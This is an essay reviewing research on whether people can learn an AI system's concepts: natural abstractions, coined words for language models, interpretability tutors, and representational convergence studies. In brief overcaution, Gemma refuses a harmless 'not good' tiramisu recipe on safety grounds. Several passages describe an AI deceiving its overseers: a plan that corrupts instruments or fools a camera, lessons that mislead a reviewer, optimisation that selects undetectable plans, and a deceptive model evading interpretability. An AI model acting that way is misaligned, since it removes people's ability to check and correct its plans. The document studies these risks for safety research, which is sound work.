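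A less silly version would be harder to catch. The second teacher could answer a question about the transistor plan with a clear lesson on memory chips that uses only familiar concepts but leaves out the one effect the plan exploits. The student would pass any exam that other people could write, and she would approve the plan with more confidence than she had before the lesson.

The obvious safeguard is to have the student predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, without the machine's help, and then to run the experiments. A teacher that only repackages what people already believe can't give her much of an advantage over other well-informed people, so if her predictions become much better than theirs, she has learned something new from the machine.

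This works only for questions whose answers people can eventually observe in an experiment. If the plan is to corrupt the instruments, a student who learns to predict the readings may be learning to predict corrupted ones. She would need independent measurements, or experiments small enough that people can inspect everything afterwards. Passing would show that she had learned the concepts the experiments tested, which may not include the one the plan depends on.

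### Shared training data

Anyone who expects alien concepts also has to explain why today's AI systems don't look more alien. Wentworth and Lorell point out that neural networks seem to contain a lot of structure that people can interpret, and that researchers can graft parts of one network onto another, or merge two networks, with some success. They take this as evidence that minds converge on common concepts by default. The Platonic representation hypothesis makes the stronger claim that AI models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable.

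A sceptic can accept all the observations and attribute them to the training data. These systems learned mostly from photographs, text and code that people made. People photograph things that interest them, at human scales, and they write using human concepts. The word "infection" helps to predict what doctors will write next whether or not it marks a real division in nature. A network trained on such material would learn human concepts even if many other sets of concepts were just as good.

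We can illustrate how much this weakens the evidence with made-up numbers. Suppose the observed convergence has a 95% probability if the world fixes the concepts, and a 90% probability if the convergence comes mostly from shared data. Seeing it then multiplies the odds on the first explanation by 95/90, or about 1.06. Somebody who gave that explanation a 50% probability should raise it to about 51%.

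Proponents of the hypothesis reply that convergence should get stronger as the data become more varied. They argue that narrow data produce strange concepts because those concepts only have to work on that data. A system trained on satellite images, medical scans, protein structures and many other kinds of data would have to find summaries that work across all of them. This is plausible, but people also designed the instruments that produced those datasets, chose what to point them at, and used resolutions that suited human purposes.

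A learner with different sensors might need different concepts. People expect a moving object to keep going for a while after they stop pushing it. But a bacterium that stops swimming comes to rest within less than the width of an atom, because at its scale the water's viscosity overwhelms its momentum. A learner that only ever saw that world would have little use for the concept of coasting. A learner's concepts also depend on its goals. A walker's map of a valley shows the river, and a geologist's map shows the underlying rock. Both maps are accurate, but a learner with only one of these purposes has no reason to draw the other map.

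People can still understand all of these examples. Biophysicists understand how bacteria swim, and a walker can learn to read a geological map. Different sensors and goals are a good reason to expect different concepts, but a much weaker reason to expect concepts that people can't learn. Wentworth would add that some summaries, such as the temperature of a gas, don't depend on the observer's purposes.

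The data explanation is damaging mainly because it weakens premise 3. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay against the hypothesis, disputes the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge. Networks trained on the same human internet are not a wide variety of systems. A concept that nobody has ever had is also missing from everything people have written, so we can learn almost nothing about it from evidence that networks absorb human concepts from human writing. Systems that surpass people without learning from them are more informative. One example is AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Yudkowsky uses the same example in *AGI Ruin* for a different purpose.

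### A few untranslatable concepts

The alien view doesn't need most of a system's concepts to be alien. Suppose 2% of them have no usable translation, and a plan relies on 50 concepts drawn independently from the whole stock. The chance that a person can follow all of them is

(1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 0.36

so nearly two plans in three contain something she can't assess. With 1% and a plan that relies on 20 concepts, the chance that she can follow everything is about 82%.

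Assuming independence favours the pessimist, because untranslatable concepts may well cluster in a few specialised areas, such as protein folding, and leave most plans unaffected. The reviewer can also reject any plan with a step she doesn't understand. If she always notices when she doesn't understand a step, the only harm from a small share of alien concepts is that she rejects some useful plans.

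She may not know, though, since a step like the transistor attack would look harmless to her. Selecting the best plan makes this worse. Suppose a system searches through 10,000 plans, and only 100 of them fool the camera in ways she can't detect. If the system predicts perfect footage from those 100 and slightly worse footage from the rest, it will pick one of the 100 every time. This is what Wentworth means when he says that, if the hypothesis fails, people die once a system applies enough optimisation pressure to break the translation.

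Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. He argues that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI system's plan, the system must be much weaker than they are in that domain, and that people could not check in advance any plan powerful enough to make the world safe. This seems too strong as a general claim about checking, because verifying an answer is often far easier than finding it. A mathematician can confirm a proof that she would never have discovered. But Yudkowsky's argument is about plans. Unlike a proof, a plan can't be checked from the page alone, because its effects depend on a world that the reviewer only partly understands.

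### What would count against this view

It's unclear what it would mean for the alien view to turn out true or false unless its defenders commit to a test. Finding "wheel" inside a network trained on human photographs would be weak evidence against it. Fluent English answers would be weak evidence too, since a human simulator also produces them. Yudkowsky already expects a shared concept of the electron, so finding one wouldn't count against his view. One reader of Wentworth's post raised the same problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, saying he wasn't sure what it would mean for it to turn out true or false.

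A reasonable test would use a system that outperforms people in some domain and learned little or nothing from them. Let L_0 be people's average prediction error on new cases before any teaching, L_1 their error after it, and L_AI the system's own error. The share of the system's advantage that people have acquired is

R = (L_0 − L_1) / (L_0 − L_AI)

An R of 1 means people have caught up with the system, and an R of 0 means they learned nothing useful. They would have to make the predictions unaided. The new cases should include rare ones and choices about what to do, because those are where people would be expected to have trouble if the system thinks in alien concepts.

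If R stayed high as successive systems pulled further ahead of people, that would be strong evidence against the alien view. The view predicts that R will fall, but R could also fall because the teaching was poor or because the concepts were natural but too large for anyone to learn.

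## The case that people can learn concepts they do not already share

People might be able to learn an AI system's concept even if it is new to everyone. Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their position on this possibility. They assume that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, so they have to defend premise 4 without relying on the first three premises.

### Two overlapping sets

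In 2022, Kim represented the concepts people have and the concepts machines have as two overlapping sets, H and M. The concepts that only machines have make up M − H. The Go program AlphaGo may have used such a concept in 2016, when its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised expert players. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the program had learned a general pattern on the board that no person had thought of, and they wrote in early 2025 that people had yet to understand it.

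Hewitt and colleagues don't trust the overlap between human and machine concepts either. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, because the familiar word "sentiment" encourages people to assume that the machine's concept matches theirs.

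Hewitt and colleagues argue that M − H, the set of concepts that machines have and people lack, should grow as machines overtake people, because those machines can do things people don't know how to do. Some people expect human and machine concepts to merge as models grow, since the overlap has expanded so quickly. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have seemed to be closing only because machines were still catching up with people.

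Wentworth could agree with all of that. The islanders' H didn't contain snow, and a superhuman system will presumably know of many things like snow. But M − H would also contain any messy shortcuts the system relies on, and Kim's drawing doesn't separate what people could learn from what they couldn't. The main evidence that people can learn some of M − H is a study in which four top chess grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero.

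### Adding one word to a frozen model

Hewitt and colleagues propose that people and machines should communicate through neologisms, new words for concepts that existing human vocabulary does not capture. Their method uses a language model's embeddings. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. The rest of the network computes with those lists.

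The method adds one row to the table:

1. Choose a new word w that appears in no existing text, and give it a starting embedding E_w, either at random or by copying another word's.
2. Write requests x that contain w. Pair each with a chosen response y_c that shows the concept and a rejected response y_r that doesn't.
3. Adjust E_w until the model favours the chosen responses, and leave every other number in the network fixed.

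In symbols, training looks for

min over E_w of the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

where the loss L is low when the model prefers y_c to y_r. Without the new word in the prompt, the model behaves exactly as it did before. Since only one input has changed, the word also can't give the network any new ability. It can only bring out behaviour that the network was already able to produce.

In their first demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues took length requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words" and replaced "ensure" with a new word. Google's Gemma model never met the length limits on their test requests with the ordinary wording, but met them much more often with the new word.

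A second word stood for diversity. During training, the chosen response came from a stronger model that had seen its own earlier responses and had to write something different. The test asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within ten tries about 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)^10). Without the new word, Gemma guessed 5 or 7 so often that it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number in 100 tries. The new word made its guesses more varied and raised that chance considerably.

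Both words teach the model a human concept, whereas premise 4 is about people learning concepts from the model. A third experiment started with the model's own concept. Gemma wrote several responses to each request and scored them, and its highest- and lowest-scoring responses were used as training pairs for a word meaning "good by Gemma's standards". Gemma then rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when the prompt asked for "extremely good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not good" ones.

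People can learn a little about Gemma's preferences by comparing the responses. It tends to give effusive writing high scores, and it often gives refusals its lowest scores. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma declined on safety grounds. But this description of its preferences uses only ordinary English words, so the experiment doesn't show people learning a concept they lacked.

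### What makes a new word useful

Hewitt and colleagues argue that successful words are neither too specific nor too general, and they give "doomscroll" as a fairly precise example and "vibe" as a vaguer one. A word for the exact position of every chair around one table would almost never be used again, while "thing" conveys very little. A useful word also combines with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Its concept must be within the learner's reach, as in Vygotsky's zone of proximal development.

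Hewitt and colleagues argue for coining new words, though they accept that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, given enough of them. They point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. This is a good argument for coining words once people understand a concept, but it's less helpful before then, because the learner still has to get through the description, or through enough examples to replace it.

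These requirements partly reintroduce premise 3, because a concept that is short enough to learn and applies in many situations is close to being a compact summary of the world. People can learn a concept they don't already share with the machine, but if M − H consists mostly of shortcuts that each work in a handful of cases, few new words will be worth coining.

### Asking a model what its new word means

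In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple properties of an answer in a small version of Gemma. The training included examples of each word in use but no definitions. They then asked Gemma what each word meant, which they call self-verbalization. Sometimes they asked for synonyms, and sometimes they asked twelve open-ended questions and had a stronger model, Gemini, condense the replies into one description.

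They tested a description by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word and measuring how much Gemma's behaviour changed. A score of 0% means Gemma answered as usual, and 100% means it showed the property as strongly as the training examples did.

| Property | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
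| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, even though the model had never seen a definition. But they worked on Gemma, and a person might understand them quite differently. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to give random words, cut sentences short and make spelling mistakes, and it very reliably produced wrong answers. A fluent answer with a false date is also wrong, though, and someone who had learned the concept from this description wouldn't recognise it as an example.

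Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the new word that made it answer in a single sentence. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, although only Gemma had learned the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it makes both models answer more briefly but doesn't mean brevity to people.

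Some synonyms may reflect the embedding a word started with and reveal little about the meaning it gained in training. The word for short answers started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of the embedding for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated".

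In one later experiment, Hewitt and colleagues used a property that people don't already have a word for. They trained three new words together, for answers that were short, answers that contained more numbers, and answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced the last kind of answer 67% of the time when prompted with the new word for it, "likely", and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. When asked for all three properties at once, Gemma again did better with the words than with examples, with a combined score of 0.48 against 0.39.

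"Likely" is about as close as these experiments come to a concept in M − H, and it would be easy to test whether people can learn it. Researchers could show people pairs of answers, reveal which answer Gemini gives the higher probability, and then have them choose in new pairs. A second group could also read Gemma's description of the word. If that group did better on the new pairs, the description would have taught people something. Using the word to control Gemma wouldn't show that people had learned the concept, since someone can type "likely" into a prompt and get the intended effect without knowing what it means.

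### A tutor that adapts to the student

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a large language model (LLM) should teach people to understand it through conversation. Over many turns, the model would infer what the user knows and where she is confused, and offer explanations she may not have thought to ask for. The user would build a picture of how the model works. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" interpretability, in which researchers open up a network and examine its parts.

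In their hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero that can talk finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complicated positional play. It introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond what she can solve alone, and answers her questions as she works through them.

This seems a much more promising way to teach than a one-line description, because the tutor can discover that a student has taken "wrong" to mean "garbled" and correct her. But ARC's human simulator would also need a detailed model of the user's beliefs, which it would use to tell people what they expect to hear. Improving the tutor's model of the student would therefore make it better able to do this as well as to teach.

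Kim and colleagues accept that their method depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one, so they recommend inspective methods where the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two by altering a model's internals while it explains itself and looking for explanations that don't fit the alteration. That would catch some deception, but if nobody understands a concept yet, researchers may not know which explanations fit.

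It's also hard to measure how well such a tutor teaches. The student's replies shape the lesson, so two students may get very different lessons, and examiners may not be able to check superhuman knowledge directly. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could replace students in some tests. The word "lack" is a reason for caution, because a model might follow a lesson that would mean nothing to a person.

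### What a model can put into words

A tutor can explain only what it can express. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which internal representations a model can report. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a neuroscience theory in which a thought becomes conscious when many parts of the brain gain access to it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on that comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but a tutor only needs to be able to report its representations.

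The study's main tool is the Jacobian lens. A small change to the activations in an early layer alters the final layer, and therefore alters how likely the model is to produce each token, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues measured these effects over a thousand prompts and averaged them into one matrix J for each layer. For activations h, the lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

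scores = W · norm(J h)

Here norm rescales the numbers, and W is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens. The top-scoring tokens are the ones that h generally makes the model more likely to output, whether or not it outputs them this time. Each token has its own direction in activation space, and Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the set of activations that can be formed by combining a small number of these directions, typically up to 25.

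In one test, they told Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly just before Claude answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, Claude answered "Rugby". They then split Claude's full representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5%.

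Silent reasoning also depended on the J-space. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appears in the lens along the way. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant," the answer became 6. Across 90 such prompts, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken concept changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, while swapping the rest of the concept did so 28% of the time. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

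A lot of Claude's processing takes place outside the representations that the lens shows. Given a passage in Spanish and asked to name an author in that language, Claude normally named García Márquez, and it named Victor Hugo after researchers swapped Spanish for French in those representations. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap. In another test, Claude broke lines of text at the right width while no character count appeared in the lens. When asked for the count, it answered correctly, and number words appeared in the lens.

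That last result is encouraging for Hewitt and colleagues, because it shows that a model can sometimes report information it normally uses without reporting it. A tutor might likewise be able to report whatever lies behind a good forecast. But people already have names for every concept in these tests, including numbers, spiders and Spanish, so the tests can't show whether a model can reason with a nameless concept or explain one to anybody.

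The lens would have trouble finding a nameless concept in any case, because it has only one direction per token. Even "photosynthesis" shows up only as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that covers about 12,700 common words, but someone has to choose the words in advance. A concept in M − H might appear as several loosely related words, or among the readouts that Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret. They don't know whether those readouts are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that they failed to recognise.

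The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations, but this doesn't show that most of Claude's concepts can't be put into words. Much of the rest concerns syntax and bookkeeping, and it also includes most of the representation of an ordinary concept like a sport. The worrying possibility is that a superhuman skill has become automatic. The model could then use a concept in every forecast without being able to describe it, as a native speaker may follow a rule of grammar she can't state.

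A coined word might help with such a concept, because the word is trained on examples of the model's behaviour and doesn't need the model to describe itself first. In experiments so far, though, Gemma could read the new words but not write them. A tutor would have to do both before it could use a coined word to tell a student when the concept applies.

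## Do separately trained AI systems represent the world alike?

According to premise 2, learners with different designs and different experience arrive at the same summaries of the world. Researchers can test part of this by running two AI systems on the same material and comparing their representations. The most informative comparison is between a vision model trained only on images and a language model trained only on text. The two models share no training data, although people both took the photographs and wrote the text.

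The usual measures of similarity between two networks compare relations between inputs, such as which photographs lie close together in each network's activation space. Comparing the activations one by one would make no sense, because two networks usually have different numbers of them, and the twelfth activation in one has no special connection with the twelfth in the other.

### Three measures and a small example

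Suppose a vision model sees photographs of six living things, a language model reads captions for the same photographs, and each model represents every item by a single number.

| | Dog | Wolf | Trout | Salmon | Oak | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| Language model | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 4 | 5 |

Both models place each item next to its closest relative, but their wider layouts differ. The vision model places the fish near the dog and the wolf, while the language model places the trees near them.

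**Mutual k-nearest neighbours** lists the k items closest to each item i in model A, does the same in model B, and measures how much the two lists overlap:

score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

With k = 1 the score is 1, because every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models. With k = 2 it drops to 0.5, because only one of each item's two nearest neighbours is the same in both models. For example, the dog's two nearest neighbours are the wolf and the trout in the vision model, but the wolf and the oak in the language model.

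Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of items. With six items and k = 2, that is 0.4, so a score of 0.5 is hardly better than chance. With 1,000 items and k = 10, the chance level is about 0.01.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)**, a method from neuroscience, ranks every pair of items from closest to furthest apart in each model and then correlates the two rankings. The six items form 15 pairs, and the correlation is about 0.04.

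**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** also uses every pair, but it takes account of the sizes of the relations as well as their order. It first subtracts each model's average representation. For every pair of items i and j, it then takes the inner product of their representations, which is large and positive when both lie far from the average in the same direction. Write K_ij for these products in one model and L_ij for those in the other:

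CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

Standard CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and for these two models it is about 0.02. The same pair therefore scores 1, 0.5, 0.04 or 0.02, depending on the measure and on k. Many of the disagreements about real models also come from differences in the measure or its settings.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that more capable models get closer to representing the reality that produces them.

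Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training objective and data. They tested each model on 19 image classification tasks. They measured how similar two models' representations were by taking 1,000 photographs of places and checking how many of each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Models that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another, while the weak models' representations varied.

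They then compared vision models with language models from three families, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours for the captions matched a vision model's neighbours for the images. This relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched the language models more closely.

The scores were low, with the highest at about 0.16 out of 1. At that score, the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. They had also tried CKA, but found only a very weak trend. They chose to compare neighbours partly because the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That reason seems sensible, but it means we can learn little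 from their main evidence about how the models arrange things that aren't closely related.

They propose three causes of convergence:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten, so models that have to do more have fewer options.
- **More capacity.** If there is a best representation, a large network is more likely to be able to reach it than a small one.
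- **A preference for simplicity.** Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also proves convergence for an idealised world. Suppose beaches appear in 10% of scenes, umbrellas appear in 10%, and both appear together in 5%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in only 1% of scenes, so they occur together five times as often as chance predicts. A learner trained to judge whether two observations occurred close together ends up with representations whose inner product equals the logarithm of this ratio, here log 5 ≈ 1.6, plus a constant. If images and text both record every event without losing anything, the ratios are the same in both, so the learners arrive at the same similarities.

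Research on colour gives some support to the idea that separately trained AI systems represent the world alike. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs, and compared the result with how language models arrange colours internally. The two arrangements were roughly the same, and both resembled people's judgements of which colours are alike.

Real images and captions lose information, though. Huh and colleagues point out that a description leaves out most of what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no photograph can easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect models to converge only as far as their inputs share information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions made the language models' representations more similar to those of the vision models.

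The argument about tasks also applies only to systems that have to do many things well, and this limitation matters more for superhuman systems. Huh and colleagues accept that a specialist, such as a system that predicts protein structures, may do better with shortcuts or with representations "detached from reality". Premise 3 has to rule out those shortcuts. Even if the hypothesis is true of general-purpose models, it gives little reason to expect that people can learn the concepts of a narrow system that surpasses them in one field.

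### How width and depth inflate the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons why larger models can look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

Width, the number of dimensions in a representation, can raise CKA similarity scores even when the representations are unrelated. Two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with n rows for the inputs and d columns for the dimensions, have a CKA of roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.33 for 512 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,096. The effect is smaller in real networks, because their activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than random numbers do, but it still grows with width. Mutual nearest neighbours mostly avoids the problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, doesn't depend on d.

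The other reason is that deeper models have more layers to compare. Nobody knows in advance which layers should match, so researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768. The highest of 768 chance scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 144.

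Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by calibrating the scores:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, and find the highest score again. Repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of these scores exceed.
4. Report (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the observed score is below τ.

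With made-up numbers, a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.45 give a calibrated score of 0.09. A neighbour score of 0.16 and a threshold of 0.02 give 0.14, so calibration hardly changes that score.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia images as Huh and colleagues. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that the apparent convergence in overall layout was largely an artefact of size, while the agreement about neighbours is real.

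A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, so "largely" is accurate. But a version of CKA that uses only small distances showed no agreement after calibration. The models seem to place the same items near each other, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

### From a thousand images to fifteen million

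In a collection of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour may not be very near. The closest match to a photograph of a car might be some other vehicle, and a vision model and a language model could both choose it because nothing else is closer. With a million images, both models can find closer matches, but these no longer agree. The vision model can find a car in the same pose, and the language model can find a caption that mentions the same make.

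Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by adding images while keeping the original 1,024 as the queries. For one vision model and one language model, the score for k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million, which means the two models shared about one neighbour for every twelve query images. For k = 1, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

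Agreement by chance also becomes much rarer as the collection grows, which makes the test harder, but this explains only a small part of the fall between vision and language. Scores for pairs of language models and pairs of vision models were much more stable as the collection grew, between 0.35 and 0.62. Relative to chance, the score between vision and language rose, from about 14 times the chance level for 1,024 images (0.135) to about 12,000 times for 15 million (0.008). But Koepke and colleagues point out that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, and they found that most of the matches surviving in the larger collections were near-duplicate pictures that they had failed to remove.

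The score did stay stable when Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the collection as the collection grew. The original experiment used about the same proportion, ten neighbours out of 1,024, so it tested whether the models agree on roughly which 1% of pictures are related to a given one, which is a matter of broad categories. With a million images, the trend with capability likewise vanished for k = 10 and returned when k was 1% of the collection.

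Koepke and colleagues then used ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, to look at what the models share. Agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between pairs of vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. Keeping only the three strongest directions of variation in each model gave an RSA of 0.75, and adding all the others reduced it to 0.55. Models of the same kind were also similar along the other directions, so those directions weren't noise.

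Longer captions helped, but only up to about 100–250 words, so short descriptions can't fully explain the remaining gap. Koepke and colleagues compare the models to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular species perceives it.

One of their results partly conflicts with the view that vision and language models share only broad categories. For the ordering of pictures within a single category, agreement between vision and language reached 77–85% of the ceiling for vision models. So when the captions are rich, a language model's representations capture much of the information about which dogs of one breed look alike. They match vision models less well on the relative distances between pictures across the whole collection.

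### Shared links, different distances

Mutual nearest neighbours and CKA differ in two ways. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and counts only which items are related, while CKA covers the whole collection and depends on how strongly the items are related. When the trend appears in one measure but not the other, either difference could be responsible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two differences by using a new measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances.

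Their measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all n items into one network. The tree always has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of these that two models share. In the example with six living things, the vision model's tree links dog to wolf, wolf to trout, trout to salmon, salmon to oak, and oak to elm. The language model's tree has the same three links between close relatives but uses different links to connect the pairs to each other, so the score is 3/5.

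You et al. tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on the 1,024 Wikipedia images. Even after calibration, every pair agreed about the links more than chance would predict, and agreement generally rose with capability. They conclude that the representations converge in their overall structure as well as in local neighbourhoods.

I think this overstates the result a little. If no two distances are equal, the minimum spanning tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of the tree's links are about as local as links can be. In the small example, the models share the three nearest-neighbour links but differ in the two long links that determine the layout. The tree's overlap with the nearest-neighbour links may also help explain why the tree scores followed the neighbour scores so closely across the 204 pairs (rank correlation 0.968).

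The results on distances are clearer. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight between 0 and 1, according to how well the two models agree on its length:

weight = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two models after rescaling, and τ sets how strict the comparison is. This τ is unrelated to the calibration threshold. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is about 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1, and practically zero for τ = 0.01.

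At τ = 1, the neighbour and tree scores kept 86% and 83% of their original values. At τ = 0.1 they kept 39% and 35%, and at τ = 0.01 only about 6% each. Some fall was inevitable, because τ = 0.01 requires agreement to within about 1%, which few people would expect of two separately trained networks. The scores also rose less with model capability as the test became stricter, which is more informative than the fall itself. Better models are more alike in which things they group together, but there is much less sign that the distances between those things are converging.

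### Why the results conflict

Gröger and colleagues say that local agreement persists, while Koepke and colleagues say that it collapses. Both sets of measurements can be correct, because the two groups mean different things by "local". Gröger and colleagues count ten neighbours out of 1,024 as local. Koepke and colleagues consider that a fairly coarse grouping and regard only much smaller neighbourhoods as fine-grained. I find Koepke and colleagues' interpretation more convincing because it predicted what would happen in a larger collection.

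Findings on CKA also appear to conflict. Gröger and colleagues found that its trend mostly disappears, while Koepke and colleagues found high values on ImageNet even after calibration. They could both be right, because models could share much of their overall layout without sharing more of it as they improve. The two studies also used different captions. Gröger and colleagues used Wikipedia's own, which are often too short to describe the picture in much detail, while Koepke and colleagues wrote new ones of up to 500 words with the help of a language model.

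Captions also explain part of a dispute about recent models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the Wikipedia images and found that, among the strongest, agreement with vision models no longer rose with scores on tests of science, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models across several sets of captions. On the Wikipedia captions, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46. On the detailed, human-written captions in the DOCCI dataset, it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after the researchers shortened those captions to a tenth of their length, so how clean the captions are seems to matter more than how long they are.

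The trend also held for science questions, with a correlation of 0.73, but Herbst and colleagues found no significant correlation with skill at mathematical word problems. That makes sense if vision and language models share knowledge about what things are like, since arithmetic doesn't depend much on how things look.

Herbst and colleagues also help show what counts as a high score. With good captions, their best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained specifically to match images with text. Two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. Compared with these scores, 0.3 is substantial agreement.

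But they used 1,024 images at a time, so their results don't address the objection about larger collections. Koepke and colleagues did test whether poor captions explained the lower scores in larger collections, by rewriting the captions for a million images. The new captions raised the scores, but scores still fell as the collection grew. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that similarity depends on the test data as well as on the models. A claim that two models "agree" is incomplete without a description of how similar the test items were to each other.

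### Shared information that models barely use

Even if two models contain the same information, they may not use it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They trained a linear probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then tested the probe on another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. The models therefore share some information about correctness, but not much that this probe can find.

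Usama and Chang then removed the directions that the probe relied on and counted how many answers changed. 1.5% of answers changed on the few problems that all 14 models in the main group had solved, and 5.5% changed on a larger set that at least ten of those models had solved. The researchers conclude that the shared information has little influence on the answers.

The conclusion is fair for this kind of information, but it provides little evidence about concepts such as "wheel" or "infection". The probe tested for signs that the model was about to be right. Removing those signs may not change how the model reaches its answers, just as a student who lost all sense of how confident to be in her sums would still do the same sums. The test also removed only information that a linear probe can read, as Usama and Chang acknowledge.

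Some of their other results are a better reason for caution. In three of the four subjects, the models' representations were more alike on problems that most models got wrong, although the difference was negligible for common sense. Mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Overall, CKA was 0.897 for the hardest group of problems and 0.830 for the easiest. Two models can therefore resemble each other because they fail in the same way, so a teacher shouldn't take agreement between AI systems as evidence that they are right.

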